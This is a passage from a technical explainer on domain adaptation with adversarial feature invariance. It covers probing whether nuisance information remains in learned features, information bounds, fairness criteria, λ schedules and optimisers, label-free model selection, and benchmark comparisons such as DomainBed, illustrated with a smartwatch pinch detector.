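where ρ is the same in every domain and ψ can change. The engineer learns ρ from labelled training domains and estimates ψ from unlabelled target data.

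Suppose x is walking speed, and people differ in how often they pinch at each speed. At 3 miles an hour, the average jolt strength is 1.0 in windows with a pinch and 0.4 in windows without one, for every user. If a new user's windows at that speed have an average strength of 0.46, the proportion p with a pinch satisfies 1.0p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.46, so p = 10%. Here ψ is the average strength, 0.46, and ρ is the rule that converts it into a probability.

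The method needs an effect of the label, such as the jolt, whose average, given the label and x, is the same in every domain. For L labels it needs L − 1 such effects, and they must respond differently enough to the labels for the equations to have a single solution. Footsteps that strengthen the jolts of only some users would violate the assumption.

The inputs x cannot be effects of the label. In the example, the method estimates how often people pinch at 3 miles an hour, not which window contains the pinch. An engineer could use Bayes' rule to combine this rate with the jolt in each window, but only if the whole distribution of jolts for each label is stable, not just the average.

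In simulations designed to satisfy its assumptions, with two labels and one stable effect, the method was about 95% accurate, while an ordinary neural network reached about 45%. Goddard and Xiang also tested the method on a laboratory light tunnel, where the task was to predict a lamp's brightness from electrical and optical measurements. They changed the range of brightness between domains but not how brightness affected the sensors, and the neural-network version of their method beat every alternative they tried. They list the need for exact invariance as a limitation, because real mechanisms can drift slightly through measurement error or ageing equipment.

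### What unlabelled data cannot separate

All these methods require some relationship between the domains to hold despite the shift. Wu and colleagues point out that, for any algorithm and any source data, the trained model will perform badly on some target data. The hardest cases are when the nuisance changes the signal exactly as a change in the label would.

In the air-shower formula, suppose real showers produce 26% more signal at every distance than the simulation assumes. Multiplying 10^E by 1.26 is the same as adding 0.1 to E, so every real shower looks exactly like a simulated one with a label 0.1 higher. The unlabelled data would be the same if the simulation were right and the real spectrum lay 0.1 higher. A change in steepness leaves a pattern across the nine stations that an energy change cannot produce, but this error leaves no such pattern. Reweighting would therefore use the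 wrong spectrum, and further rounds of training would not reveal the error.

For the watch, the equivalent is a footstep that produces the same readings as a pinch. If nothing else in the signal separates the two, no method can detect the pinches reliably, even with labels. Labels would still correct the estimated pinch rate, and a modest sample of labeled walking windows would be enough to tell a rate of 50% from 81%.

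## Is the nuisance really gone from the features?

The quickest way to check whether adversarial training has removed a nuisance is to look at the adversary's loss. With equal numbers of seated and walking windows, an adversary that can only guess has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69, per window. Researchers still use this check. For example, in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes of the samples. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, which they took to mean that the encoder had suppressed the attributes. They also acknowledge that features can still leak the attributes even after stronger adversarial training.

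An adversary loss at chance shows only that this particular adversary can't currently predict the nuisance variable from the features. A probe, which is a new classifier trained on the frozen features, can often still predict it.

### How an adversary can fail while the information remains

No adversary's average loss can be lower than H(D | Z), the loss of an ideal one. It follows that

```
information about D in Z = H(D) − H(D | Z) ≥ H(D) − adversary's loss
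```

The adversary's loss gives a lower bound on how much information the features contain about the nuisance variable. When the adversary performs at chance, that bound is zero, so the features could still contain any amount of this information.

The adversary may be too small or have had too few training steps, or it may have learned to recognise features that the encoder no longer produces. Suppose the only feature is +1 for seated windows and −1 for walking ones, and the adversary gives the correct domain a probability of 88%. The reversed gradient pushes the two groups towards each other. If a large step makes them swap places, the adversary is wrong about every window and its loss jumps to 2.13, three times the chance level. The feature still separates the domains perfectly, so a new probe would be right every time.

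Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo saw something similar with artificial points in three clusters (*Stabilizing Adversarial Invariance Induction from Divergence Minimization Perspective*). After about 40 training steps, the adversary's loss climbed above log 3, the highest loss an ideal adversary could have, while the loss of a new classifier with the same architecture stayed level or fell. They explain that the reversed gradient moves each cluster away from where the current adversary recognises it, but not necessarily towards the other clusters. An adversary loss well above chance should therefore be treated as a warning rather than as evidence of especially good removal.

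### Probing text features

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested the method on Twitter messages. The label was either a message's sentiment, taken from its emojis, or whether the message mentioned another user. The nuisance was the message writer's race, gender or age group. The race labels were predicted from location and word choice. Each nuisance had two values, and the data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

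With sentiment as the task and race as the nuisance variable, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 epochs of training with gradient reversal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same data. The probe reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training.

| Label | Nuisance | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
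|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some of the information, though very little about gender and age. The probe was no larger than the adversary, so size cannot explain the gap between their accuracies. Probes trained on 90% of the encoder's training messages still identified the nuisance in the remaining 10%, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the encoder had not fully hidden it even in the messages it trained on. The most likely explanation is that the adversary had to keep adjusting to a changing encoder, while the probe could train on fixed features.

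Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, larger adversarial weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn the main task. Some settings helped with one nuisance but not with another, and none removed the information completely.

A year later, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the probes on writers who were not in the training data. After adversarial training, the probes' accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still slightly above chance. On most other samples, including hotel reviews and other social media, the same probes did no better than guessing. This was largely true even when the encoder had been trained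 without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on patterns peculiar to the original sample.

This is a good reason to test probes on new people, but it does not show that the features of the other texts lack information about gender or age. The probes were trained only on Twitter messages, and the features of a hotel review may encode the same attribute differently. Training a new probe on each kind of text would have been a more direct test. Barrett and colleagues also did not retest race, which had originally leaked the most.

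### Identity in activity data

Iwasawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise activities, then measured how well probes could identify the person wearing the sensors from the learned features. They used the Opportunity data, recorded during a breakfast routine, and trained on three of four people at a time. Probes identified the wearer with 94% to 98% accuracy without an adversary and 59% to 69% with one, still well above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally represented people. The adversarial results are the lowest probe accuracies among networks that lost at most one percentage point in activity recognition, so they show the method at its best.

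Their own version trains the encoder so that the adversary's output for one person's window resembles its average output for other people's windows. This gives the encoder a target to match, rather than only something to avoid. This version reduced identification to between 41% and 49%. On a second data set, USC-HAD, its advantage was small (50%, compared with 51% for the ordinary adversary), and when they allowed a loss of three points, the ordinary adversary did far better, at 18%.

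### Limiting information without an adversary

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, avoid the moving contest altogether. They derive a maximum for the information that the features carry about the nuisance:

```
I(Z; D) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | D)
        = I(Z; X) − H(X | D) + H(X | Z, D)
        ≤ I(Z; X) − H(X | D) + reconstruction loss
```

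I(Z; D) is the information that Z and D share. The first line holds because the encoder computes Z from X alone, so once X is known, D adds no information about Z. The last line introduces a decoder trained to reconstruct the input from the features and the nuisance. Its loss cannot be lower than H(X | Z, D).

H(X | D) does not depend on the encoder, so training only has to reduce the other two terms. One penalises all the information the features carry about the input, and the other penalises poor reconstruction. The decoder receives the nuisance as a separate input, so storing it in the features too would increase the first penalty without improving reconstruction. For the watch, the decoder would be given the fact that the user was walking, and the features would need to describe only the rest of the signal. The encoder adds random noise to its output, which limits how much information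 the features can carry.

Minimizing the decoder-based estimate of the information is safer, because a weak decoder makes the estimate too high, whereas a weak adversary makes it too low. The bound still can't be used to confirm that the nuisance is gone, because H(X | D) is unknown and Moyer and colleagues have to approximate the first term.

One comparison used US census data, with income as the label and sex as the nuisance. A probe identified sex correctly for 77.6% of people with the new method, which uses no adversary, and for 88.8% with an adversarial method, even though the adversary had predicted sex poorly during training. Always guessing "man" would be right for 67.5%, so the new method removed more information about sex than the adversarial one, but not all of it. Income predictions were about equally accurate, at 84.2% with the new method and 83.1% with the adversarial one.

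The link between sex and income does not explain the remaining ten points. By the census figures given earlier, men are the majority of both high and low earners, so the best guess from income alone is always "man". Income still carries some information about sex, but accuracy is a poor measure of it, because a probe using only income would score no higher than the majority rate.

### Invariant features and invariant predictions

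Adaptation greatly improved the predictions in the air-shower experiment when the signal fell more steeply than the simulation assumed, even though the features still revealed the domain. Kharuk found that the adversary's loss settled at ln 2 whether adaptation succeeded or failed. Kharuk then fitted a logistic regression to half of the frozen features. On the other half, it separated the domains with 94% accuracy after successful adaptation, compared with 83% without adaptation.

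The adversary had a hidden layer and the logistic regression did not, so the adversary probably did not fail for lack of capacity. An accuracy of 94% on two equally common domains means the features carry at least 0.67 of the 1 bit needed to identify the domain.

Kharuk's explanation is that a network must measure the steepness to correct for it, and the steepness reveals the domain. In a simplified pinch detector, for example, feature a is the total jolt in a window and feature b is the part that comes from footsteps.

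| Window | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, no pinch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sitting, pinch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Walking, no pinch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Walking, pinch | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Feature b identifies walking perfectly, but the prediction a − b is right in every row and does not depend on this. Deleting b to hide whether the user is walking would make the detector worse, because a = 1 means a pinch in one domain and no pinch in the other.

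**Generalisation** requires correct predictions in the new domain. The features may reveal the domain, as long as the label predictor uses that information properly. Invariant features don't guarantee correct predictions, as we saw with the alignments that swapped pinches with other windows. Leaked information is still a risk, because if the user starts running, b may take values that never occurred in training, and the subtraction may no longer be right.

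Privacy depends on what leaves the device. If the watch sends its features to a server, anyone with access to them can train a probe, so the features must hide the wearer's identity. If the watch sends only its final output, only that output must hide it. Adding noise to the features may protect the wearer when one noisy version is available, but not when several are. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested noisy encoders on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. Three encoders passed the probe test when the probe received one noisy version of each image's features, but failed when it received the average features or several noisy versions.

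Fairness is usually a requirement on decisions. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group, and equalised odds requires the same error rates among people with the same label. Parikh and colleagues show that marginally invariant features guarantee demographic parity and conditionally invariant features guarantee equalised odds. Neither kind of invariance is necessary, because two groups can have equal rates at the chosen threshold even if their features differ. Small gaps in the decisions are therefore no evidence that the features hide group membership. After training with gradient reversal on the X-rays, for example, the gap in error rates between men and women was only 3 to 4 points, but probes could still identify sex with an AUC of about 0.95.

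### Within each label

Parikh and colleagues also tested methods that align the groups' feature distributions without an adversary. The table gives results on Dutch census data, where the label was whether a person had a high-level occupation. They had removed half of the positive examples among women, which left about 20% of women and 62% of men with positive labels.

| Training | Probe AUC, everyone | Probe AUC, within a label | Gap in predicted rates | Gap in error rates | AUC for the label |
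|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.77 | 30 points | 5 points | 0.90 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1 point | 31 points | 0.71 |
| Conditional invariance | 0.68 | 0.56 | 27 points | 3 points | 0.89 |

In the second row, sex was slightly easier to detect than before among people with the same label, although it seems to have disappeared when the probe is tested on everyone. Using only the probe tested on everyone would have made this row look best. This is the distortion described earlier for unequal label rates, and it came with a large drop in accuracy. In the third row, much of what the first probe detects is the label itself.

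### An audit for the watch

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the pinch detector's features still reveal walking. These experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute features for people whose data trained neither the encoder nor the adversary. Divide these people into three groups, for training the probes, choosing their settings and testing them.
2. Train probes of increasing capacity, from logistic regression to boosted decision trees and networks with one, two and three hidden layers. Choose the strongest on the second group and report its result on the third.
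3. Run the same probes on an encoder trained in the same way with an adversarial weight of zero. Compare both results with the majority rate, and with probes trained on randomly shuffled domain labels. Report AUC or loss as well as accuracy.
4. Repeat the test separately for windows with and without a pinch.
5. Run the probes on the detector's output too. Then measure missed pinches and false alarms at each walking speed, and add recorded footsteps to seated windows to see how often the output changes.

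The variety of probes in the second step matters. In the X-ray study, after one removal method, linear probes scored near chance, but nonlinear probes reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.91. If the nuisance is the wearer's identity, the procedure needs to change because a probe cannot identify people who were absent from its training data. The probe can instead predict whether two windows come from the same new person, as the pair adversaries did.

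A probe that clearly beats chance on new people shows that the features carry the nuisance in that population, but not that the label predictor uses it. The probe learns its own function of the features, and the label predictor may ignore the nuisance information or, as with a − b, use it to cancel the effect of walking. Only the fifth step tests this. In the X-ray study, ordinary training for fluid in the lungs gave features that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98 within each label, but the disease scores computed from them predicted it with an AUC of only 0.61.

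If a probe scores at chance, the features may still contain the nuisance, because a larger probe or more training examples might reveal it. The test set may also be too small to detect a slight effect. With 1,000 independent windows, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a true accuracy of 52% would be easy to miss. Windows from the same person are not independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

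Parikh and colleagues handle this by requiring the upper confidence limit of the probe's AUC to be at most 0.55. The scores for fluid in the lungs passed in all three training runs, with within-label AUCs of 0.510 to 0.515. The scores for an enlarged heart had similar AUCs, 0.514 to 0.516, but failed because their upper limits were just above 0.55. A constant output also passed, so the engineer should always report how well the detector finds pinches alongside the probe results.

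## How is the method trained and tuned without labels from the new domain?

Before training, an engineer must decide whether to adapt at all, how strongly, and with which optimiser. The usual approach is to try several settings and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on new data, but the engineer has no labels from walking users and so can't count the errors.

### Deciding whether to adapt

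If the engineer knows how often each label occurs in each domain, they should first correct for any difference. For example, if a diary study shows that people pinch in half of the seated windows and a tenth of the walking ones, an ordinary adversary will use that difference to tell the domains apart. The engineer should therefore reweight the seated windows to match the walking pinch rate before adding an adversary. If the domains differ in no other way, it is best not to adapt.

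To test whether the signal has changed too, Kharuk trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on source data alone. Kharuk then divides the autoencoder's average reconstruction error on target data by its error on held-out source data. In the air-shower experiment, this ratio was 1.0 when only the energy spectrum differed, because the autoencoder was trained on all energies and its training data already included similar showers. The ratio was about 20 when either the pulse shape or the shower physics differed.

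The reconstruction-error test can mislead on other data. Suppose pinch windows have an error of 3 and other windows an error of 1. If pinches fill half of the seated windows but only a tenth of the walking windows, the average error is 2 for seated users and 1.2 for walking users. The ratio of walking to seated error is then 0.6, although the signal has not changed. A slow wave from arm swing could also raise the ratio without making the detector less accurate. The worst case is a footstep that looks just like a seated pinch, because the autoencoder reconstructs it well and the detector mistakes it for a pinch. A high ratio is therefore good evidence that the signal has changed, but a ratio near 1 does not show that the detector is still accurate.

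### Batches and the adversary

Ganin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images, half from each domain, so the adversary cannot lower its loss by favouring the more common domain. The label predictor's loss and the adversary's loss don't have to use the same source examples, and Kharuk draws a separate batch for each. For the watch, the label predictor could train on seated windows, half of which contain a pinch, while the adversary compares walking windows with a different sample of seated windows, only a tenth of which contain one.

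Adversaries vary in size. Kharuk's adversary has one hidden layer of 32 units, while Iwasawa and colleagues used layers of 800 and 400 units for activity data. Ganin and colleagues cut theirs to a single layer of 100 units for MNIST to save time. Given the theory, an adversary at least as capable as the label predictor is a sensible starting point.

The adversary usually receives the same features as the label predictor. Attaching it to an earlier layer can leave it with too little context. For example, if its input covered only a tenth of a second of wrist motion, it could not use the regular rhythm that distinguishes footsteps from pinches, and it might treat the jolt itself as the nuisance.

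### Raising λ gradually

Early in training, the adversary's gradient is mostly noise, and the label predictor has not yet found useful features. Ganin and colleagues therefore raise λ from 0 while they lower the learning rate μ. With p as the fraction of training completed, the schedules are

```
λ(p) = λ_max · [2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1]
μ(p) = 0.01 / (1 + 10p)^0.75
```

They set λ_max to 1. The last column below is the product of the two, which sets how far the reversed gradient moves the encoder at each step.

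| Training completed | λ | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.0059 | 0.0027 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

If the adversary's gradient stays the same size, its influence peaks about a fifth of the way through training and falls to half that peak by the end. Ganin and colleagues tuned the learning-rate schedule to keep source error low, but they did not tune the λ schedule.

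Kharuk uses the same curve with a much smaller λ_max. The best range was about 0.04 to 0.09 when only the shower physics differed, and 0.005 to 0.02 when the pulse shape differed as well. One likely reason for these small values is that Kharuk's label loss is a squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, which soon becomes much smaller than the domain loss. A value of λ from one paper is therefore of little use for a network with a different label loss.

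The schedule for λ should apply only to the gradient that reaches the encoder, so that the adversary can keep adapting as the encoder changes. Placing λ inside the reversal layer does this. Multiplying the whole domain loss by λ also slows the adversary's training, to a twentieth of its normal speed when λ is 0.05. Ganin and colleagues note that dividing the adversary's learning rate by λ corrects for this.

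### Why the updates may not settle

In the earlier example with two weights, the encoder and the adversary circled their saddle point and drifted outwards. A real network also has forces that pull its weights back, such as the label loss. Let a be the strength of that pull and b the strength with which each weight pushes the other. Measured from the saddle point, the updates for the encoder's weight w and the adversary's weight u are

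```
w ← w − μ(a·w + b·u)
u ← u − μ(a·u − b·w)

(new distance)² = (old distance)² · [(1 − μa)² + (μb)²]
```

The distance to the saddle point shrinks only if the learning rate μ is below 2a/(a² + b²), where a is the strength of the pull towards the saddle point and b is how hard the two weights push each other. With a = 0.1, the limit is about 0.2 when b = 1 and about 0.002 when b = 10. If a = 0, no learning rate shrinks the distance.

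*Domain Adversarial Training* derives a similar limit on the learning rate for full networks and applies it to a game with three weights. The formula gives a maximum of about 0.0006 for that game. The paper gives 0.0062, but the weights already diverge at 0.001.

The simplest solver it recommends calculates the gradients, takes a trial step, calculates them again, and moves from the starting point using the average of the two sets of gradients. In the two-weight example without any pull, this reduces the outward drift per turn from 37% to less than 0.1%. On a transfer from synthetic images to photographs, it raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, and training took less than twice as long.

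More accurate steps don't help if the gradient points the wrong way, as sometimes happened on the artificial clusters used by Iwasawa and colleagues. One adversary update per encoder update left the features far from invariant. Eight adversary updates per encoder update worked much better, but training was still unstable and slow. Swapping the domain labels did not solve the problem either.

Their remedy, the output-matching version described earlier, is called discriminator matching. The program keeps a running average Q of the adversary's output for each user. For a window from user j, the encoder minimises

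```
sum over users i ≠ j of  KL( Q_i ‖ adversary's output for this window )

Q_i ← 0.7 · Q_i + 0.3 · average output for user i in this batch
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. In every cluster configuration tested, this came close to full invariance within the first few steps.

The benefit on images was smaller. On digits rotated to an angle absent from training, accuracy was 94.3% with discriminator matching and 92.5% with gradient reversal. But discriminator matching also included a penalty on sharp changes in the adversary's output, and an ordinary adversary with that penalty reached 93.1%. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the same two methods scored 66.9% and 66.8%. The method also lacks a general theoretical guarantee, because equal average outputs ensure equal feature distributions only if the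 adversary gives different outputs for different inputs.

### Choosing an optimiser

Kharuk found that the error in the recovered energy spectrum was three times as large with Adam, a common optimiser, as with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a momentum of 0.9, which carries over part of each previous step. Results with Adam also varied more between runs. Adam rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and Kharuk's explanation is that this amplifies the conflict between the label gradient and the reversed one. For example, where the two nearly cancel, Adam can turn the small remainder into a full-sized step.

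Two earlier studies found adversarial training less smooth or stable with Adam than with gradient descent. In the digit experiments of *Domain Adversarial Training*, plain gradient descent was the most stable optimiser. Adam was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. In *Resolving Domain Shift For Representations Of Speech In Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Ridge and Parker Jones (2024) used an adversary to make recordings from different laboratories comparable. They first used Adam for the adversary, and switching to SGD made training smoother for both the adversary and the encoder.

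Kharuk found that momentum damped the oscillations and that plain SGD was too slow, but momentum made training less stable in the digit experiments.

By contrast, *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* (2025), a study of cancer mortality, credits AdamW, a variant of Adam, with stabilising training at a constant λ. Its learning rate was 0.0001, a tenth of the value above which Adam diverged on digits, so the results may not conflict. SGD with momentum is a reasonable first choice. If the encoder trains poorly without Adam, the engineer can give the adversary its own SGD optimiser, as Ridge and Parker Jones did.

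### Choosing a model without target labels

Choosing among the trained networks is the hardest step because, as earlier examples showed, source accuracy and the adversary's loss can both mislead.

For their experiments on reviews, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation, which trains a second network in the opposite direction:

1. Set aside 10% of the source data and 10% of the target data.
2. Train a network on the remaining labelled source data and unlabelled target data, using the settings under test.
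3. Use this network to label the target training data.
4. Train a reverse network with the same algorithm. The target data with their predicted labels now act as the source, and the source data without labels act as the target.
5. Measure the reverse network's error on the source data set aside in step 1, whose true labels are known.
6. Repeat for other settings and choose those with the lowest error.

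The held-out data also determine when to stop training each network. Ganin and colleagues got better accuracy when they initialized the reverse network with the first network's weights.

Reverse validation can detect a network that has lost information about the label. If the first detector labels every walking window "no pinch", the reverse detector learns to do the same and misses every seated pinch. But reverse validation cannot detect a consistent swap, where the encoder matches seated pinches with walking windows that contain no pinch, and seated windows that contain no pinch with walking pinches. The first detector then labels every walking window wrongly, for a target error of 100%. The reverse detector learns from those wrong labels, but the swap also reverses its predictions, so it labels every seated window correctly and the reverse error is zero.

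The method also doubles the amount of training. Ganin and colleagues did not search for settings in their image experiments because of the computation required. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) includes a version called circular validation in its comparison of adaptation methods, but leaves it out for deep networks for the same reason.

Deep embedded validation (DEV) needs less computation. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), first published in 2019, reports that DEV selects models nearly as good as those chosen with target labels. DEV trains a new classifier to distinguish source features from target features, then uses its output to weight each held-out source example. Errors on seated windows that resemble walking ones therefore count more. This works if similar features indicate the same label in both domains. But if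 the encoder has made the domains indistinguishable, every weight is 1 and DEV reduces to the ordinary source loss, so it cannot detect a swap either.

### Agreement between random seeds

Kharuk's selection rule compares runs that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. After the autoencoder test has shown that adaptation is needed, the rule works as follows:

1. Train several networks with different seeds at each value of λ (Kharuk used five).
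2. Reject any run whose source error is more than three times that of a network without an adversary. Reject a value of λ altogether if it loses more than 30% of its runs this way.
3. For each remaining λ, calculate the average Wasserstein distance between the target spectra that pairs of runs predict.
4. Find the λ at which this spread peaks, and choose the larger λ with the smallest spread.

The last step is necessary because the spread is also small when λ is close to zero. The adversary then has almost no effect, and all the runs give the same unadapted answer. As λ rises, the runs begin to adapt in different ways and the spread grows. The spread falls where the runs converge on a common spectrum, and rises again when λ is large enough to disrupt training.

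In every case Kharuk studied, the rule chose a setting whose error was within 25% of the lowest error achievable by choosing with target labels. In a test on one of these cases, the spread ranked the settings perfectly. How easily a probe could separate the domains was a poor guide, with a rank correlation of 0.3. Checking whether a single network's predictions stayed the same after harmless changes to the input was misleading, with correlations of −0.4 to −0.7, because a network can make the same wrong prediction before and after the change.

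Runs with different seeds can also agree on the same wrong spectrum, as they would if every real shower were 26% brighter than simulated ones. A setting close to the best one may still give a poor result, since even the best ordinary adversary barely helped when the physics and the spectrum both differed. The evidence so far comes from one simulated experiment, by the researcher who devised the rule.

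For the watch, the engineer would need to measure agreement differently, by comparing the detectors' predictions window by window. Two detectors could both report pinches in 10% of walking windows without having any of those windows in common.

### How well label-free rules perform

*ADATIME* (2022) compares selection rules on wearable-sensor data, treating each user as a domain. For every method and data set, it tries 100 random combinations of settings, each with three seeds. The table gives DANN's macro F1 score, out of 100, averaged over ten pairs of users.

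| Data set | Lowest source loss | DEV | Five target labels per activity | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCIHAR | 87.3 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| HHAR | 76.1 | 61.7 | 73.6 | 77.9 |
| WISDM | 56.5 | 62.4 | 46.4 | 62.4 |

The source loss worked well on UCIHAR and HHAR, where the activities are about equally common, but lost 6 points on WISDM, where they are not. DEV matched the best choice on WISDM but lost 16 points on HHAR. An engineer without target labels could not know which of the two would work better.

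Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a much larger comparison, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*. They trained over 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms, including DANN, and tested 13 label-free rules on eleven transfers between sets of medical images. The best available model averaged 84.5% accuracy. Even when they used target labels to pick the best rule for each transfer, the model it chose was 6.4 points worse on average. No rule was reliable in every case. On one transfer, one rule ranked one algorithm's models well (a correlation of 0.88) but tended to rank another's in the wrong order (−0.42).

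Model selection can matter more than the adaptation. On one transfer between collections of brain scans, the best DANN model was 90.0% accurate, but the one that scored best on source data reached only 81.8%. A network trained without adaptation and selected the same way reached 81.2%.

Agreement between different algorithms may be a better guide than any single rule. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used each of the 13 rules to pick one model from every algorithm. They then averaged the picked models' predictions for each target image and chose the model that agreed most with the average. Over seven transfers, the average gap to the best model was 6.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the best individual rule. The method beat every individual rule on five of the seven. As with random seeds, it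 fails if most of the candidates share an error, such as mistaking footsteps for pinches.

### What a few target labels change

A few labelled walking windows can be enough to detect a swap. A detector with a 10% error rate gets five or more of ten random windows wrong only about once in 600 tries, while one with swapped labels gets nearly all of them wrong. Small differences in accuracy are much harder to measure. With 25 windows, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 7 points, which is far too large for choosing between neighbouring values of λ.

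In their comparison of 13 rules, Xiong and colleagues also chose models by their accuracy on a few labelled target images. With 5 brain scans, or 1% of the other collections, the chosen models had an average accuracy of 74.8%, below the 78.2% from the best label-free rule for each transfer. With 25 scans or 5%, the average rose to 79.5%, still 5 points short of the best available model. In *ADATIME*, selecting with five labels per activity gave a worse DANN model on WISDM than either label-free rule did. On UCIHAR, raising the number from five to fifteen did not improve DANN.

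If people pinch in a tenth of walking windows, a random sample of 50 would contain only about five pinches, too few to estimate what fraction of them the detector misses. The engineer could compare the candidate detectors using fewer labels by labelling windows on which they disagree, but would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate.

If walking windows are too difficult to label, the engineer can tune on labelled data from a third condition. VisDA, a competition on transfer from synthetic to real images, included a labelled validation set that differed from both the source and the target. For the watch, the engineer could label some recordings of people climbing stairs, treat them as the target domain while choosing λ, and then train on walking data with the same settings. This assumes that settings that suit stairs also suit walking.

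Labels used to choose a model should not also measure its final accuracy. Suppose 150 candidate detectors are all 80% accurate and make independent errors. On 25 labelled windows, about four of them would score 96% or more by luck, and the engineer would choose one of those.

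## Does it do better than ordinary training and other ways of handling a nuisance?

In several of the studies described so far, the network without an adversary had less data, less training or less tuning than the one with it. When researchers trained and tuned both networks equally, on the same data, the adversary usually improved results only slightly and sometimes made them worse. Most of these comparisons concern domain generalisation, so they are weaker evidence about domain adaptation, where training also uses unlabelled data from the new domain.

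### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare fourteen algorithms on seven image collections, each with several domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Rotated MNIST contains digits turned to six angles. The others are Colored MNIST, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. The researchers hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest. For each algorithm and hidden domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in all.

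They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways. In terms of the watch and its twenty known users, the rules are:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the network that is most accurate on held-out windows from the known users.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains without each known user in turn, picks the settings that work best on average for the omitted user, and retrains on all twenty.
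- **Oracle validation** picks the network that is most accurate on labelled windows from the new user, which an engineer would not have.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven collections. "Ordinary training" (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) minimises the average error on the pooled training data. The last three rows are alternatives explained below.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
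|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| DANN for each label separately | 65.6% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| MMD | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

DANN was within a point of ordinary training under every model-selection rule. It was a full point behind even when the researchers selected models using target labels, so poor model selection does not explain why it did no better. Most of its half-point deficit in the first column comes from DomainNet, where it scored 38.3% against 40.9% for ordinary training. On VLCS it was about a point ahead. Matching the features separately for each label, which should help in theory when label rates differ, did not help on average.

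Matching ordinary training is also less impressive than it sounds, because DANN with an adversarial weight near zero is almost the same as ordinary training. A search that includes small weights should therefore find a network about as good. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make this point about most of the algorithms they tested.

In their table, CORAL beat ordinary training by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, which contradicts their statement that no algorithm beat it by more than one point under any selection rule. However, they found no improvement to be statistically significant. Switching from an 18-layer network to a 50-layer one improved ordinary training by nearly four points, more than any algorithm achieved.

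The researchers acknowledge that a negative result like this holds only for the setting they tested. They used only images, and none of the algorithms saw unlabelled examples from the hidden domain.

### Newer benchmarks

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison on data that combine several kinds of signal. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among them using data from the training domains. One method, JAT, applies gradient reversal to each signal's features and to the combined features. The last column of the table gives results for a network trained on labelled data from the target domain.

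| Task and signals | Ordinary training | JAT | Trained on target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video, sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

JAT was ahead in all four rows and in six further comparisons that used other combinations of signals for the two action tasks, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. This result is more favourable than DomainBed's, though other methods beat JAT on every task. On motor faults, the task closest to a wearable sensor, JAT narrowed a 30-point gap by only one point.

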